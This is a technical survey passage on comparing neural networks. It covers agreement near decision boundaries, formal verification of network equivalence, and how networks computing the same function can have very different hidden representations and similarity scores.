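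The two teams also measured different properties. Average distance and curvature describe what kind of boundary a network has, but not where it is. Networks A and B both have flat boundaries, and the distances from their data points to those boundaries have the same distribution. However, one boundary is vertical and the other is horizontal. Two networks with the same averages may therefore be easy to fool in different directions.

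Paiton and colleagues trained five networks with each method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They found that an image's distance to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than distances varied between images for a single seed, so they trained only one seed per network on CIFAR-10. That is reasonable for their averages, but the finding doesn't show that networks trained from different seeds have the same boundary. The transfer rate of about 69% between ResNet-50s on ImageNet suggests that they often don't.

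### Agreement near the boundary as a standard

When someone compresses a network or splits it into parts, they want to know whether the result still behaves like the original. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026), Lee, Seong and colleagues argue that requiring equal test accuracy is too weak a standard, while requiring identical labels for every possible input is too strong and usually impossible to check. They propose that the new network should agree with the original near the original's decision boundary, where small changes to an input can change its label.

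In their definition, $\mathcal{N}_\tau$ is the set of inputs within a distance $\tau$ of the original network's boundary. The disagreement between the original $F$ and the new network $G$ is

$$\text{Dis}_\tau(G \mid F) = \Pr\big[G(x) \ne F(x) \,\big|\, x \in \mathcal{N}_\tau\big],$$

where $x$ comes from a chosen distribution. The new network passes if this is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

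The area near a decision boundary is a sensible place to look for small changes. If compression shifts the boundary slightly, the original and compressed classifiers disagree only on images close to the old boundary, so the shift could go entirely undetected on a test set with few such images.

Lee, Seong and colleagues also state that two networks that agree near the boundary behave almost identically everywhere. In their theorem, total disagreement is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the probability of disagreement away from the boundary. But the theorem assumes this limit, which does not follow from agreement near the boundary. For example, one network could have an extra region in the middle of one of the other's regions, far from any of the other's boundaries.

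The altered version of A comes close to this. Within 0.05 of A's boundary, the two networks disagree on only 1.1% of points spread evenly over the square. Over the whole square they disagree on 11%. To apply the theorem, we would have to know the disagreement in the rest of the square, which is almost all of it.

It is also hard to tell which inputs are near the boundary of a real network. Lee, Seong and colleagues treat an input as close to the boundary if it has a small margin, which is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The margin is zero on the boundary, but elsewhere it depends on how steeply the scores change as well as on distance. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

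A second theorem is supposed to guarantee that the disagreement measured on a sample is close to the true value. However, it treats the small-margin inputs as if they were exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of the boundary. It also uses the size of the whole sample, although the disagreement is measured only on the inputs near the boundary. For a sample of 10,000 inputs, the theorem gives an error bound of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 500 of those inputs have a small enough margin, the formula should use 500 instead, which gives a bound of 6.1 points.

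The researchers find more inputs near the boundary by combining an attack with a binary search. The attack changes an image until the classifier labels it differently. The search then repeatedly halves the line between the original and changed images, keeping the half whose ends have different labels. After ten halvings, the ends are about a thousandth of the original distance apart, with the boundary between them. The method needs only labels once the attack has succeeded, so it could be used to compare any two classifiers, not just a network and its compressed version.

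They used this to test whether networks can be split into one smaller network per label. Each part starts as a full copy of the original, so together the parts give exactly the original's labels. Training then removes neurons or filters from each part and keeps the remaining weights fixed. The parts must also differ from one another, because otherwise copies of the original would pass the test.

Text-classifying transformers mostly kept their behaviour near the decision boundary after neurons were removed, but image networks, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, often didn't. Lee, Seong and colleagues suggest that many image tasks have an intrinsic barrier to splitting networks into parts this way. The failures could also come from the procedure used to remove neurons, and a different one might have found parts that keep this behaviour. The failures show that a compressed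 image network needs to be checked near its boundary as well as on its test set.

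## Proving that two networks have the same decision regions

All the comparisons of image networks described so far rely on sampled points, whether from a test set, a plane or an attack. A sample can reveal a disagreement but can't rule one out, because the networks may disagree between the sampled points. Formal verification can rule out disagreement within a stated set of inputs, such as a small box around a photograph. A verifier tries to prove mathematically that two networks agree on every input in the set. If they don't, it can return a counterexample, which is an input on which they differ.

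### Three definitions of equivalence

In this section, $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the two networks' lists of scores for an input $x$, and $X$ is the stated set of inputs. The networks could be equivalent on $X$ in any of three senses:

- **Identical outputs:** $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$.
- **ε-equivalence:** no score differs by $\varepsilon$ or more, so $\max_i |f_i(x) - g_i(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $X$.
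- **Top-1 equivalence:** the same label has the highest score in both networks, for every $x$ in $X$.

Apart from ties, top-1 equivalence means that the two networks have the same decision regions within $X$.

Two networks $f$ and $g$ can give an input close scores but different labels. If $f$ gives the scores (2.0, 1.9) and $g$ gives (1.9, 2.0), each score differs by only 0.1, but $f$ chooses the first label and $g$ chooses the second. The networks can also choose the same label with very different scores. If $g$ gives (20, 0) instead, both choose the first label, although their first scores differ by 18.

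ε-equivalence does guarantee the same label when $f$'s highest score is at least $2\varepsilon$ above its second-highest, because the top score can fall by less than $\varepsilon$ and any other can rise by less than $\varepsilon$. How much this helps depends on $\varepsilon$. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use $\varepsilon = 15$ in one of their tests on handwritten digits. Passing that test guarantees the same label only for images on which the original network has a gap of at least 30.

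### Why ReLU networks can be compared piece by piece

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative results with zero. Each hidden neuron is therefore either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Once we fix which neurons are on, only weighted sums and constants remain, so the scores are linear functions of the input. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, write this as $f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega$ for every input in a region $\omega$.

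Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, because "this neuron is on" is a linear inequality. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has at most $2^n$ regions, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. If we overlay the regions of two networks, both networks are linear on each resulting piece. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, can then find the largest difference between their outputs on that piece.

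The altered version of network A is small enough to check by hand. A outputs 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, and the altered network does so if $x_1 - 10h$ exceeds 0.5, where the extra neuron is $h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$. The line $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5$ cuts the unit square into two pieces:

- Above the line, $h$ is off, so both networks apply the same rule and must agree.
- Below the line, $h$ is on and $x_1$ is always above 0.5, so A outputs 1. Substituting for $h$ shows that the altered network outputs 0 whenever $9x_1 - 10x_2 - 4.5 \ge 0$. The left-hand side is largest at the corner (1, 0), where it equals 4.5, so this corner is a counterexample.

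We have proved that the networks are not equivalent on the whole square. But $h$ is always off in the two small squares that contain the data, so the networks agree at every point in those squares, sampled or not.

### Geometric path enumeration

Teuber and colleagues automate this procedure for larger networks. They extend geometric path enumeration, a method for checking a single network, to two networks that may have different numbers of layers. It works as follows:

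1. Describe the input set as all points $x = c + G\alpha$, where $c$ is its centre, the columns of $G$ are directions, and the coefficients $\alpha$ lie in a polytope $P$. For a box, $P$ just limits how far each coefficient can go.
2. Send the whole set through the first network. A layer's weighted sums change $c$ and $G$ but leave $P$ alone, so this step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, check whether the neuron's input can be both positive and negative within the set. If it can, cut $P$ in two, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other, and follow each part separately.
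4. When a part reaches the end of the first network, go back to the original inputs, keep only those in that part, and send them through the second network. This may cut the part further.
5. Both networks are now linear in the same $\alpha$ on each remaining part. For ε-equivalence, find the largest difference in each score. For top-1 equivalence, take each label in turn, keep the inputs for which the first network ranks it highest, and check whether any other label can overtake it in the second network.

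If every part passes, the networks are equivalent on the whole input set. Step 4 is essential because it compares the two networks' outputs for each input. Two networks can have the same range of possible outputs and still disagree on every input.

The number of parts can double at every ReLU, so 84 hidden neurons could produce $2^{84}$ parts, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$, although the actual number is usually far smaller. Teuber and colleagues avoid some of the cuts by enclosing the ReLU's bend in a parallelogram. Passing the check still proves equivalence. But the enclosed set includes some outputs that the network can't produce, so a failure may be a false alarm, in which case the algorithm makes the cut after all. With this and other improvements, the total time for nine test problems fell from about 15 hours to 26 minutes.

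The networks were small. Four of the nine problems used networks with five inputs and hidden layers of 50 neurons, taken from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. The other five used digit images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each aircraft problem took between 85 and 327 seconds, and each digit problem between 13 and 707. An earlier method based on integer programming failed to finish three of the aircraft problems within three hours, but was faster on four of the five digit problems.

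Path enumeration also found counterexamples quickly. With a limit of two minutes per problem, it solved 890 of 900 problems, while the better version of the earlier method solved 315. The researchers had built each problem around an input on which random sampling had already found a disagreement, so the result doesn't show how well path enumeration finds disagreements that sampling misses.

### How far verification has come since 2021

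Teuber and colleagues (2021) proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can quickly establish in every case that none exists. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved that checking top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. Both results concern the worst case, so better algorithms may still be possible for the networks people use in practice.

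The 2024 paper introduces such an algorithm, VeryDiff, for comparing a network with a pruned version of itself. It keeps track of the difference between the two networks, layer by layer. If a layer's weights are $W_1$ in one network and $W_2$ in the other, and its inputs are $u$ and $v$, then

$$W_1u - W_2v = W_1(u - v) + (W_1 - W_2)v.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. When both are small, this gives much tighter limits than bounding each network separately and subtracting.

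The 2024 evaluation includes the 2021 tool, with two minutes for each problem:

| ε-equivalence problems | Proved equivalent, 2021 tool | Proved equivalent, VeryDiff | Counterexamples, 2021 tool | Counterexamples, VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 on aircraft networks | 37 | 150 | 142 | 153 |
| 701 on a digit network | 0 | 352 | 103 | 62 |

VeryDiff settled almost all the aircraft problems, but 41% of the problems for the digit network remained unsolved. That network takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The largest networks in the evaluation had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which is still small for an image classifier.

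Tracking the difference did not help prove top-1 equivalence, and even slowed the proofs down. Near the original network's decision boundary, its two highest scores are almost tied, so even a tiny difference between the networks could change the label. The researchers add that top-1 equivalence over a large part of the input space is usually false, and therefore impossible to prove, because pruning nearly always changes some labels.

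### Proving equivalence for only some of the inputs

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement in the 2024 paper. The new network has to match the original's label only where the original's confidence is at least $\delta$. Confidence is computed with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. At a confidence of at least $\delta$, the top score leads every other score by at least $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$, which is about 2.2 for 90% confidence. By the $2\varepsilon$ rule above, the label then can't change if the two networks' scores differ by less than about 1.1.

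On small networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. For some networks, though, the proof covered only inputs classified with at least 99.99999% confidence.

This requirement leaves out the inputs on which the original network is unsure, including those near its decision boundary. Lee, Seong and colleagues wanted a compressed network to agree with the original there. Leaving these inputs out can be reasonable if a human handles the uncertain cases, but not if the aim is to find out whether the two networks have the same decision regions.

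In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the requirement differently, by guaranteeing that the outputs stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other on at least a stated share of a box of inputs. They point out that a strict proof fails whether a compressed network deviates on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. Their method bounds the difference between the networks' outputs above and below by linear functions, then uses a probability inequality to limit how often that difference can exceed $\varepsilon$.

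This guarantee can be very loose. Li and colleagues give an example with one input, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.5. The difference between the two networks' outputs lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. The inequality that earlier verification methods used guarantees that the outputs are close enough on at least 13.9% of inputs, and the one that Li and colleagues use raises this to 23.6%. Calculating directly from the two lines guarantees 77.8%, because the upper line never reaches 0.5 and the lower line drops below −0.5 only when $x$ is less than about −0.56. This calculation is much harder with hundreds of inputs, which is why the methods use an inequality.

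If some disagreement is acceptable, sampling is a serious alternative to proof. By the $3/n$ rule, 10,000 random points without a violation give 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.03% of the box. A proof removes the remaining 5% risk, but sampling works on networks of any size.

### Exact boundaries on a plane

SplineCam, the method of Humayun and colleagues, works on much larger networks because it examines only a polygon on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Each neuron in the first layer switches between on and off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into regions. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer also switch along straight lines, which cut the region further. After repeating this for every layer, SplineCam finds the line in each final region where the output changes from one label to the other.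 These lines form the exact decision boundary in the polygon, up to rounding.

With $n$ lines, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to $n^2$, not $2^n$. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for an untrained network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and about 8,000 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

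To compare two networks, one could compute both sets of regions on the same plane and add up the areas where the labels match. This would give the exact area of agreement, whereas Somepalli and colleagues' method estimates agreement from 2,500 sampled points per plane. The comparison would be complete for networks A and B, whose input space is itself a plane. For photographs, it would prove agreement only on the chosen plane of the input space.

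### A fast test for one architecture

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that, for one restricted type of network, a polynomial-time test exists for whether two networks give identical outputs on every possible input. Both networks must have the same layer sizes, with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. Their parameters must also be "generic", which rules out special coincidences. For example, a network is not generic if pruning has set all the incoming weights of a neuron in its first hidden layer to zero.

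The test uses the places where a network's output bends because a neuron switches on or off. In these networks, the bends reveal enough about the parameters to describe every set of parameters that produces the same function. The test then only has to check whether the second network's parameters fit the description derived from the first.

Both restrictions seem necessary. Gegenfurtner and colleagues explain that the problem becomes coNP-hard (at least as hard as the coNP-complete problems above) if the first hidden layer can be wider than the input, or if the parameters need not be generic. The digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has the right shape, but the aircraft networks have too many layers and too few inputs (five).

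The test is also too strict for comparing decision regions. Doubling all of a network's scores changes its outputs but none of its labels. Two networks trained from different seeds would almost certainly fail the test, however similar their regions were.

### What the proofs leave out

Most equivalence proofs for image networks cover small boxes around known images. In the digit problems, each box was built around one of 100 reference images, and either every pixel could change by a few grey levels or a couple of dozen chosen pixels could take any value. A proof covers every image in these boxes, but a new handwritten 7 would almost certainly lie outside all of them. An engineer replacing a network would therefore also want a test set, which provides evidence about new images but leaves gaps between them.

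The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their results. Teuber and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that none of the available equivalence tools, including their own, has a principled argument that its proofs remain valid under rounding. Rounding matters most near a decision boundary, where it can change the label.

Verifiers can make numerical mistakes. While developing the 2021 tool, Teuber and colleagues found that their linear programming software once gave drastically different maximum values for the same problem. They then used exact fractions to confirm that a part of the input set was empty before discarding it. A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. These proofs tend to be extremely large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unused steps, which adds 7% to 20% to the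 verifier's running time.

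## Networks with the same outputs and different representations

Formal verification compares two networks' outputs, so even a complete proof of equivalence does not show how similar their hidden layers are. Networks A and C have identical decision regions, but their hidden layers differ by only one unused neuron. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much a hidden layer can vary while the outputs stay the same in two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between the layers.

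### A change that cancels out

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of incoming weights, $W_1$, to get the hidden representation $h = W_1x$. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix of readout weights, $W_2$, to get the output $W_2W_1x$. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

The hidden representation changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the new readout undoes the change, so the outputs stay the same for every input. If the outputs are scores for labels, the decision regions also stay the same.

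To see what happens to the hidden layer, Braun and colleagues use the representational similarity matrix, or RSM. If $H$ is a table of hidden activations with one column per input, then

$$\text{RSM} = H^{\top}H.$$

Each entry of $H^{\top}H$ is the dot product of two inputs' representations. Linear CKA compares two such matrices after centring them. Inserting $Q$ turns $H^{\top}H$ into $H^{\top}Q^{\top}QH$.

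Suppose the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the network simply copies its input, with $W_1 = W_2 = I$. The hidden representations are then the inputs themselves. Let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new hidden representations are $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$, and the similarity matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 10 & 101 \end{pmatrix}.$$

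The two representations were at right angles and are now less than 6 degrees apart. The two networks still give identical outputs, because the readout turns $(10, 1)$ back into $(0, 1)$. Someone who saw only the hidden layers, however, would conclude that one network treats the inputs as unrelated and the other as nearly the same.

Rotations and reflections change neither the similarity matrix nor linear CKA, but most other choices of $Q$ can change both. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the two networks above have a CKA score of 0.71. Other choices of $Q$ can bring the score arbitrarily close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, but no lower, where $d$ is the number of hidden neurons. Two linear networks with 512 hidden neurons could therefore compute the same function and have a CKA score of about 0.04.

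### Four classes of solution

Inserting $Q$ gives only some of the weights that solve a task. To describe all of them, Braun and colleagues divide the directions in which inputs can vary into three kinds: relevant, irrelevant and unobserved. Suppose a network predicts the cost of posting a parcel from its weight, how dark its wrapping is, and whether it is going abroad. All the parcels in the training data stay within the country. Weight affects the cost, so it is relevant. The wrapping varies in the data but doesn't affect the cost, so it is irrelevant. Whether the parcel is going abroad never varies in the data, so it is unobserved.

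A hidden layer can respond to the wrapping as long as the readout cancels the effect. It can respond to the destination in any way at all without changing its outputs on the training data. The researchers then distinguish four classes of solution, all of which have the lowest possible squared error on the training data:

| Class of solution | What the weights minimise, besides training error | Same outputs for every possible input? | Same similarity matrix on the training data? |
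|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No | No |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the whole function | Yes | No |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the size of the hidden activations and readout weights | No | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, the size of all the weights | Yes | Yes |

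Here $X$ contains the training inputs, one per column. The third column of the table matters only if these inputs don't span the input space. If they do, all four classes compute the same function.

In the parcel example, a general solution could charge any amount for parcels going abroad. A least-squares solution charges nothing extra for them, because any response to an unobserved direction would make the function larger. However, $Q$ can still stretch and skew its hidden layer. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden layer on domestic parcels is fixed up to rotation, but the response to foreign parcels can be anything, because the norm includes activations only on training inputs.

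The 2-by-2 example shows why minimising the weights determines the similarity matrix. The original network has $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 = 2 + 2 = 4$, and the altered one has $102 + 102 = 204$. If $Q$ stretches the hidden layer by a factor $q$ in some direction, the readout has to shrink it by the same factor, so that direction contributes $q^2 + 1/q^2$ to the total. This is smallest, at 2, when $q = 1$. The total therefore stays at its minimum only under changes that stretch nothing. These are rotations and reflections, which leave every dot product unchanged.

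Minimising the activations instead of the incoming weights works in a similar way but generally leads to a different similarity matrix. In a minimum representation-norm solution, multiplying this matrix by itself gives the table of dot products between the network's outputs on the training data, so inputs with similar outputs have similar representations. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the matrix also reflects how similar the inputs themselves are. The two kinds of solution are the same if the inputs are whitened, meaning they vary equally and independently in every direction.

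Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the network's particular weights. In one demonstration, a network learned where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. In the task-specific solutions, items that were close together in the hierarchy had similar representations. A task-agnostic solution produced the same outputs, but its table of activations, 16 neurons by 16 items, formed a picture of an elephant.

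### Random walks through the solutions

To test common ways of comparing representations, Braun and colleagues took random walks through networks' weights, changing them slightly at each step while keeping the training error at its minimum. The networks had 16 hidden neurons and were trained on four inputs, each with six features and a random two-number target.

They first tested linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations from another's. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that two systems process information in similar ways. In the random walks, scores were slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function, but they depended much more on the class of solution. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks' activations well even when the functions differed. The lowest scores came from predicting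 a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one, even when both networks computed the same function.

This follows from how much of the input each layer keeps. The four training inputs vary in four directions, but only two are relevant to the two outputs. A least-squares solution usually keeps all four, so a regression can recover the inputs from its hidden layer and then use them to predict the hidden layer of any other linear network. A task-specific solution keeps only the two relevant directions, and no regression can recover the other two. High predictivity therefore shows that the source layer contains the information in the target layer, but the two networks may use that information to compute different things.

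Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems by correlating their similarity matrices. Here the researchers used distances between representations instead of dot products. Whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific networks. But a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network didn't correlate perfectly even when they computed the same function, because each type of network has its own similarity matrix.

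The size of these swings is probably weak evidence about real networks, since four inputs give only six distances to correlate. Braun and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations and note that the exact results depend on the task and settings. The constant correlations are more informative, because the theorems guarantee them for any number of inputs.

### A picture of elephants in a ReLU network

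Nobody has a full description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues studied them experimentally. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on the 50,000 training images of MNIST, starting from small weights. The trained network had similar activations for images of the same digit.

Then they chose 1,024 of the training images and adjusted the weights until the table of activations for those images, with one row per neuron and one column per image, looked like a picture of two elephants. They used a constrained optimisation method to keep the network's label for every training image the same. The original and altered networks therefore had 100% output agreement on the training set, but their hidden layers looked nothing alike.

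The two networks may still have different decision regions, because the constraint covered only the training images. The $3/n$ rule gives no bound on how often they disagree on new images, because it requires test points that were not used to produce the networks.

Using 1,024 images also makes the demonstration easier, because each neuron has to produce only 1,024 activations with its 784 incoming weights, one per pixel. Drawing a picture across all 50,000 images would probably be much harder.

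### Changes that preserve the whole function

Some changes to a ReLU network leave its outputs the same for every possible input, and only these guarantee unchanged decision regions. Each entry of the similarity matrix is a sum over neurons, in which every neuron contributes the product of its activations for two inputs. This makes it easy to see what each change does:

- Reordering the neurons, along with their weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so the matrix stays the same.
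- Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, multiplies the neuron's contribution by $\alpha^2$.
- Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doubles its contribution.
- Adding a neuron with no outgoing weight adds a new contribution, which can be as large as one likes. Network A's second neuron is of this kind.

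The last three changes can make the similarity matrix task-agnostic, as Braun and colleagues confirmed on their MNIST network. For example, if the extra neurons have random incoming weights and large activations, the matrix will mostly reflect those neurons, even though the readout doesn't use them.

An arbitrary $Q$ would not work here because there is a ReLU between the two layers. In a linear network, we can flip the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the same flip would make a neuron that received 2 receive −2 and output zero. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* gives the exact condition. A matrix has the same effect before and after a ReLU only if each row and column has a single nonzero entry, and that entry is positive. Such a matrix can reorder and rescale neurons but not mix them. So without spare neurons,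 ReLU networks have much less of this freedom than linear ones.

Braun and colleagues list a fifth change, which alters the incoming weights only in directions that never occur in the training data. This preserves the outputs only on inputs with no component in those directions, although they describe it as preserving the function. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, changing its weights by any amount leaves the outputs for those images the same, but could change the label of an image where that pixel is grey.

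### Comparing neurons by when they are active

If reordering and rescaling neurons never affect the output, they arguably shouldn't affect a measure for comparing hidden layers either. Linear CKA is unaffected by reordering but can change when individual neurons are rescaled. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* proposes a measure that is unaffected by either, because it depends only on which inputs turn each neuron on.

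A neuron's activation region is the set of inputs for which its weighted sum is positive. Multiplying the sum by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so this rescaling doesn't change the region. The distance between two neurons is measured on a sample of inputs. Among the inputs that activate at least one of the neurons, it is the share that activate only one. An algorithm then pairs each neuron in one layer with a neuron in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. The distance between the layers is the average distance over these pairs.

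In the experiment, two networks with 32 hidden neurons each learned to tell whether a point in a square lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. The average distance between their layers was 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.170 with a faster approximation. The paper interprets this as relatively high similarity. Half of the neuron pairs had a distance below 0.1, but two pairs were above 0.8, so some neurons had no real counterpart in the other network.

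It is hard to tell whether 0.156 is low without knowing how two unrelated layers would score. With two-number inputs, each neuron switches on along a straight line, and the 32 lines in one network will often have fairly close matches among the 32 in another. If all the lines passed through the centre of the square at random angles, as they would in untrained networks whose constants start at zero, the average distance after matching would be roughly 0.2, so training may have added little to the similarity.

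The measure compares representations, despite the word "functional" in its title. It doesn't use the outgoing weights, so two networks can be at distance zero and assign opposite labels. A neuron with no outgoing weight can also increase the distance without affecting any label.

### Sensitivity to noise

Trained networks often have similar representations, even though many different ones would support the same function. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because task-specific representations have a practical advantage, and they tested three possible advantages on linear networks.

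A derivation of all the solutions to a training task that also minimise error on a second dataset shows that they include task-agnostic ones. So in this setting, better generalisation does not explain why a network's representation is task-specific, and test error cannot be used to tell whether it is.

Robustness to noise in the input doesn't help either. If random noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ affects each number in the input, the expected error is

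$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Noise added to the input passes through the whole network, so its effect on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which doesn't change when $Q$ is inserted. Least-squares solutions are the most robust to this noise, but their hidden layers can still take almost any form.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in a readout weight gets multiplied by a hidden activation, and an error in an incoming weight gets multiplied by a readout weight. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error across $P$ training inputs is

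$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + \text{constant}\right).$$

This sum defines minimum representation-norm solutions, so exactly those solutions are the most robust to weight noise. In the 2-by-2 example, the sum is 4 for the original network and 204 for the altered one, so the same weight noise does about 51 times as much damage to the altered network, not counting the constant. Networks that must tolerate weight noise should end up with the same similarity matrix on the training data, though their outputs in unobserved directions can still differ.

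The results for ReLU networks were similar. Braun and colleagues trained eight networks on MNIST and applied the changes described above. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased test error. Input noise harmed only the networks whose weights had been altered in unobserved directions, which confirms that this change does not preserve the whole function. Weight noise harmed the networks with rescaled, duplicated or extra neurons more than the originals. Duplication did the least harm of the three, because noise in the copies partly averages out.

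### Which solutions training finds

The theorems describe which solutions exist, but training may never find most of them. Gradient descent often leads to solutions with small weights. If it always found a minimum weight-norm solution, two linear networks trained on the same data would have the same similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with this possibility. They produced the elephants with a special optimisation procedure, because ordinary training would not have done so.

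Some theory supports the reply. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied linear networks trained with SGD, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. Its finite steps and random batches act roughly like an extra penalty on the size of the gradients. They proved that if two networks minimise this penalty as well as the training error, all their hidden layers have the same similarity matrix, up to an overall scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. Nearly all solutions with the same training error lack this property. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment that found such a match between every pair of layers in two linear networks trained on differently transformed versions of MNIST. It leaves nonlinear networks to future work.

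The proof assumes that label errors are random and independent of the input, and that both networks learn from the same labels. The second assumption matters. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained linear networks to copy their input, as in the 2-by-2 example, but added random noise to the target outputs. Each layer had a skip connection, so setting all the trained weights to zero would have solved the task.

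SGD generally didn't find that solution. Let $g$ be the squared length of the hidden representation of an input such as $(1, 0)$, and let $\lambda$ be the variance of the label noise in the same coordinate. The gradient penalty for that coordinate is proportional to

$$g + \frac{\lambda}{g}.$$

Large activations make the readout's gradients noisier. Small activations require large readout weights, which amplify the label noise on its way back to the first layer. The best compromise is $g = \sqrt{\lambda}$. If the noise variances in the two coordinates are 1.6 and 0.4, SGD should produce

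$$\text{RSM} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.26 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix},$$

whereas equal noise of variance 1 gives the identity matrix. The trained networks closely matched these predictions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the effect of uneven noise but generally didn't remove it.

SGD thus removes nearly all of the freedom in these networks, but the solution it selects depends on the noise in the labels as well as on the function. Two networks could learn the same function from labels with different noise and end up with different similarity matrices. The solution also depends on how the weights are written. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute, SGD did drive the weights to zero. The claim that training favours low-norm solutions is therefore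 too simple even for linear networks.

There is some evidence that nonlinear networks can produce the same outputs with different representations, but that ordinary training rarely leads them to do so. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks that process a sequence step by step on tasks from neuroscience, and penalized each new network if the activity of earlier ones could linearly predict its own. The resulting solutions had different representations, which also changed over time in different ways. As with the classifiers that Lee, Yao and Finn rewarded for disagreeing, the researchers had to change the training objective to get these differences.

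### Noise and sample size

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied how the quality and amount of training data affect the similarity of representations. For each input, they found the nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and measured how near that neighbour is to the input in the other network's hidden layer. The score is zero if neighbours in one layer can't be used to predict distances in the other, and higher scores mean closer alignment.

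They started with two-layer linear networks that learned from separate samples of the same noisy linear rule. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the rule with the strength of the noise. For $n$ training examples with $d$ features each, where $n$ is greater than $d$, they derived a correlation between the two networks' representations that determines their score:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{n/d - 1}}.$$

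With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as features, but only 0.33 when there are 1.1 times as many. It falls to zero at $n = d$, the interpolation threshold, and rises again when there are fewer examples than features. Simulations agreed with the formula. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, except that their alignment stayed above zero.

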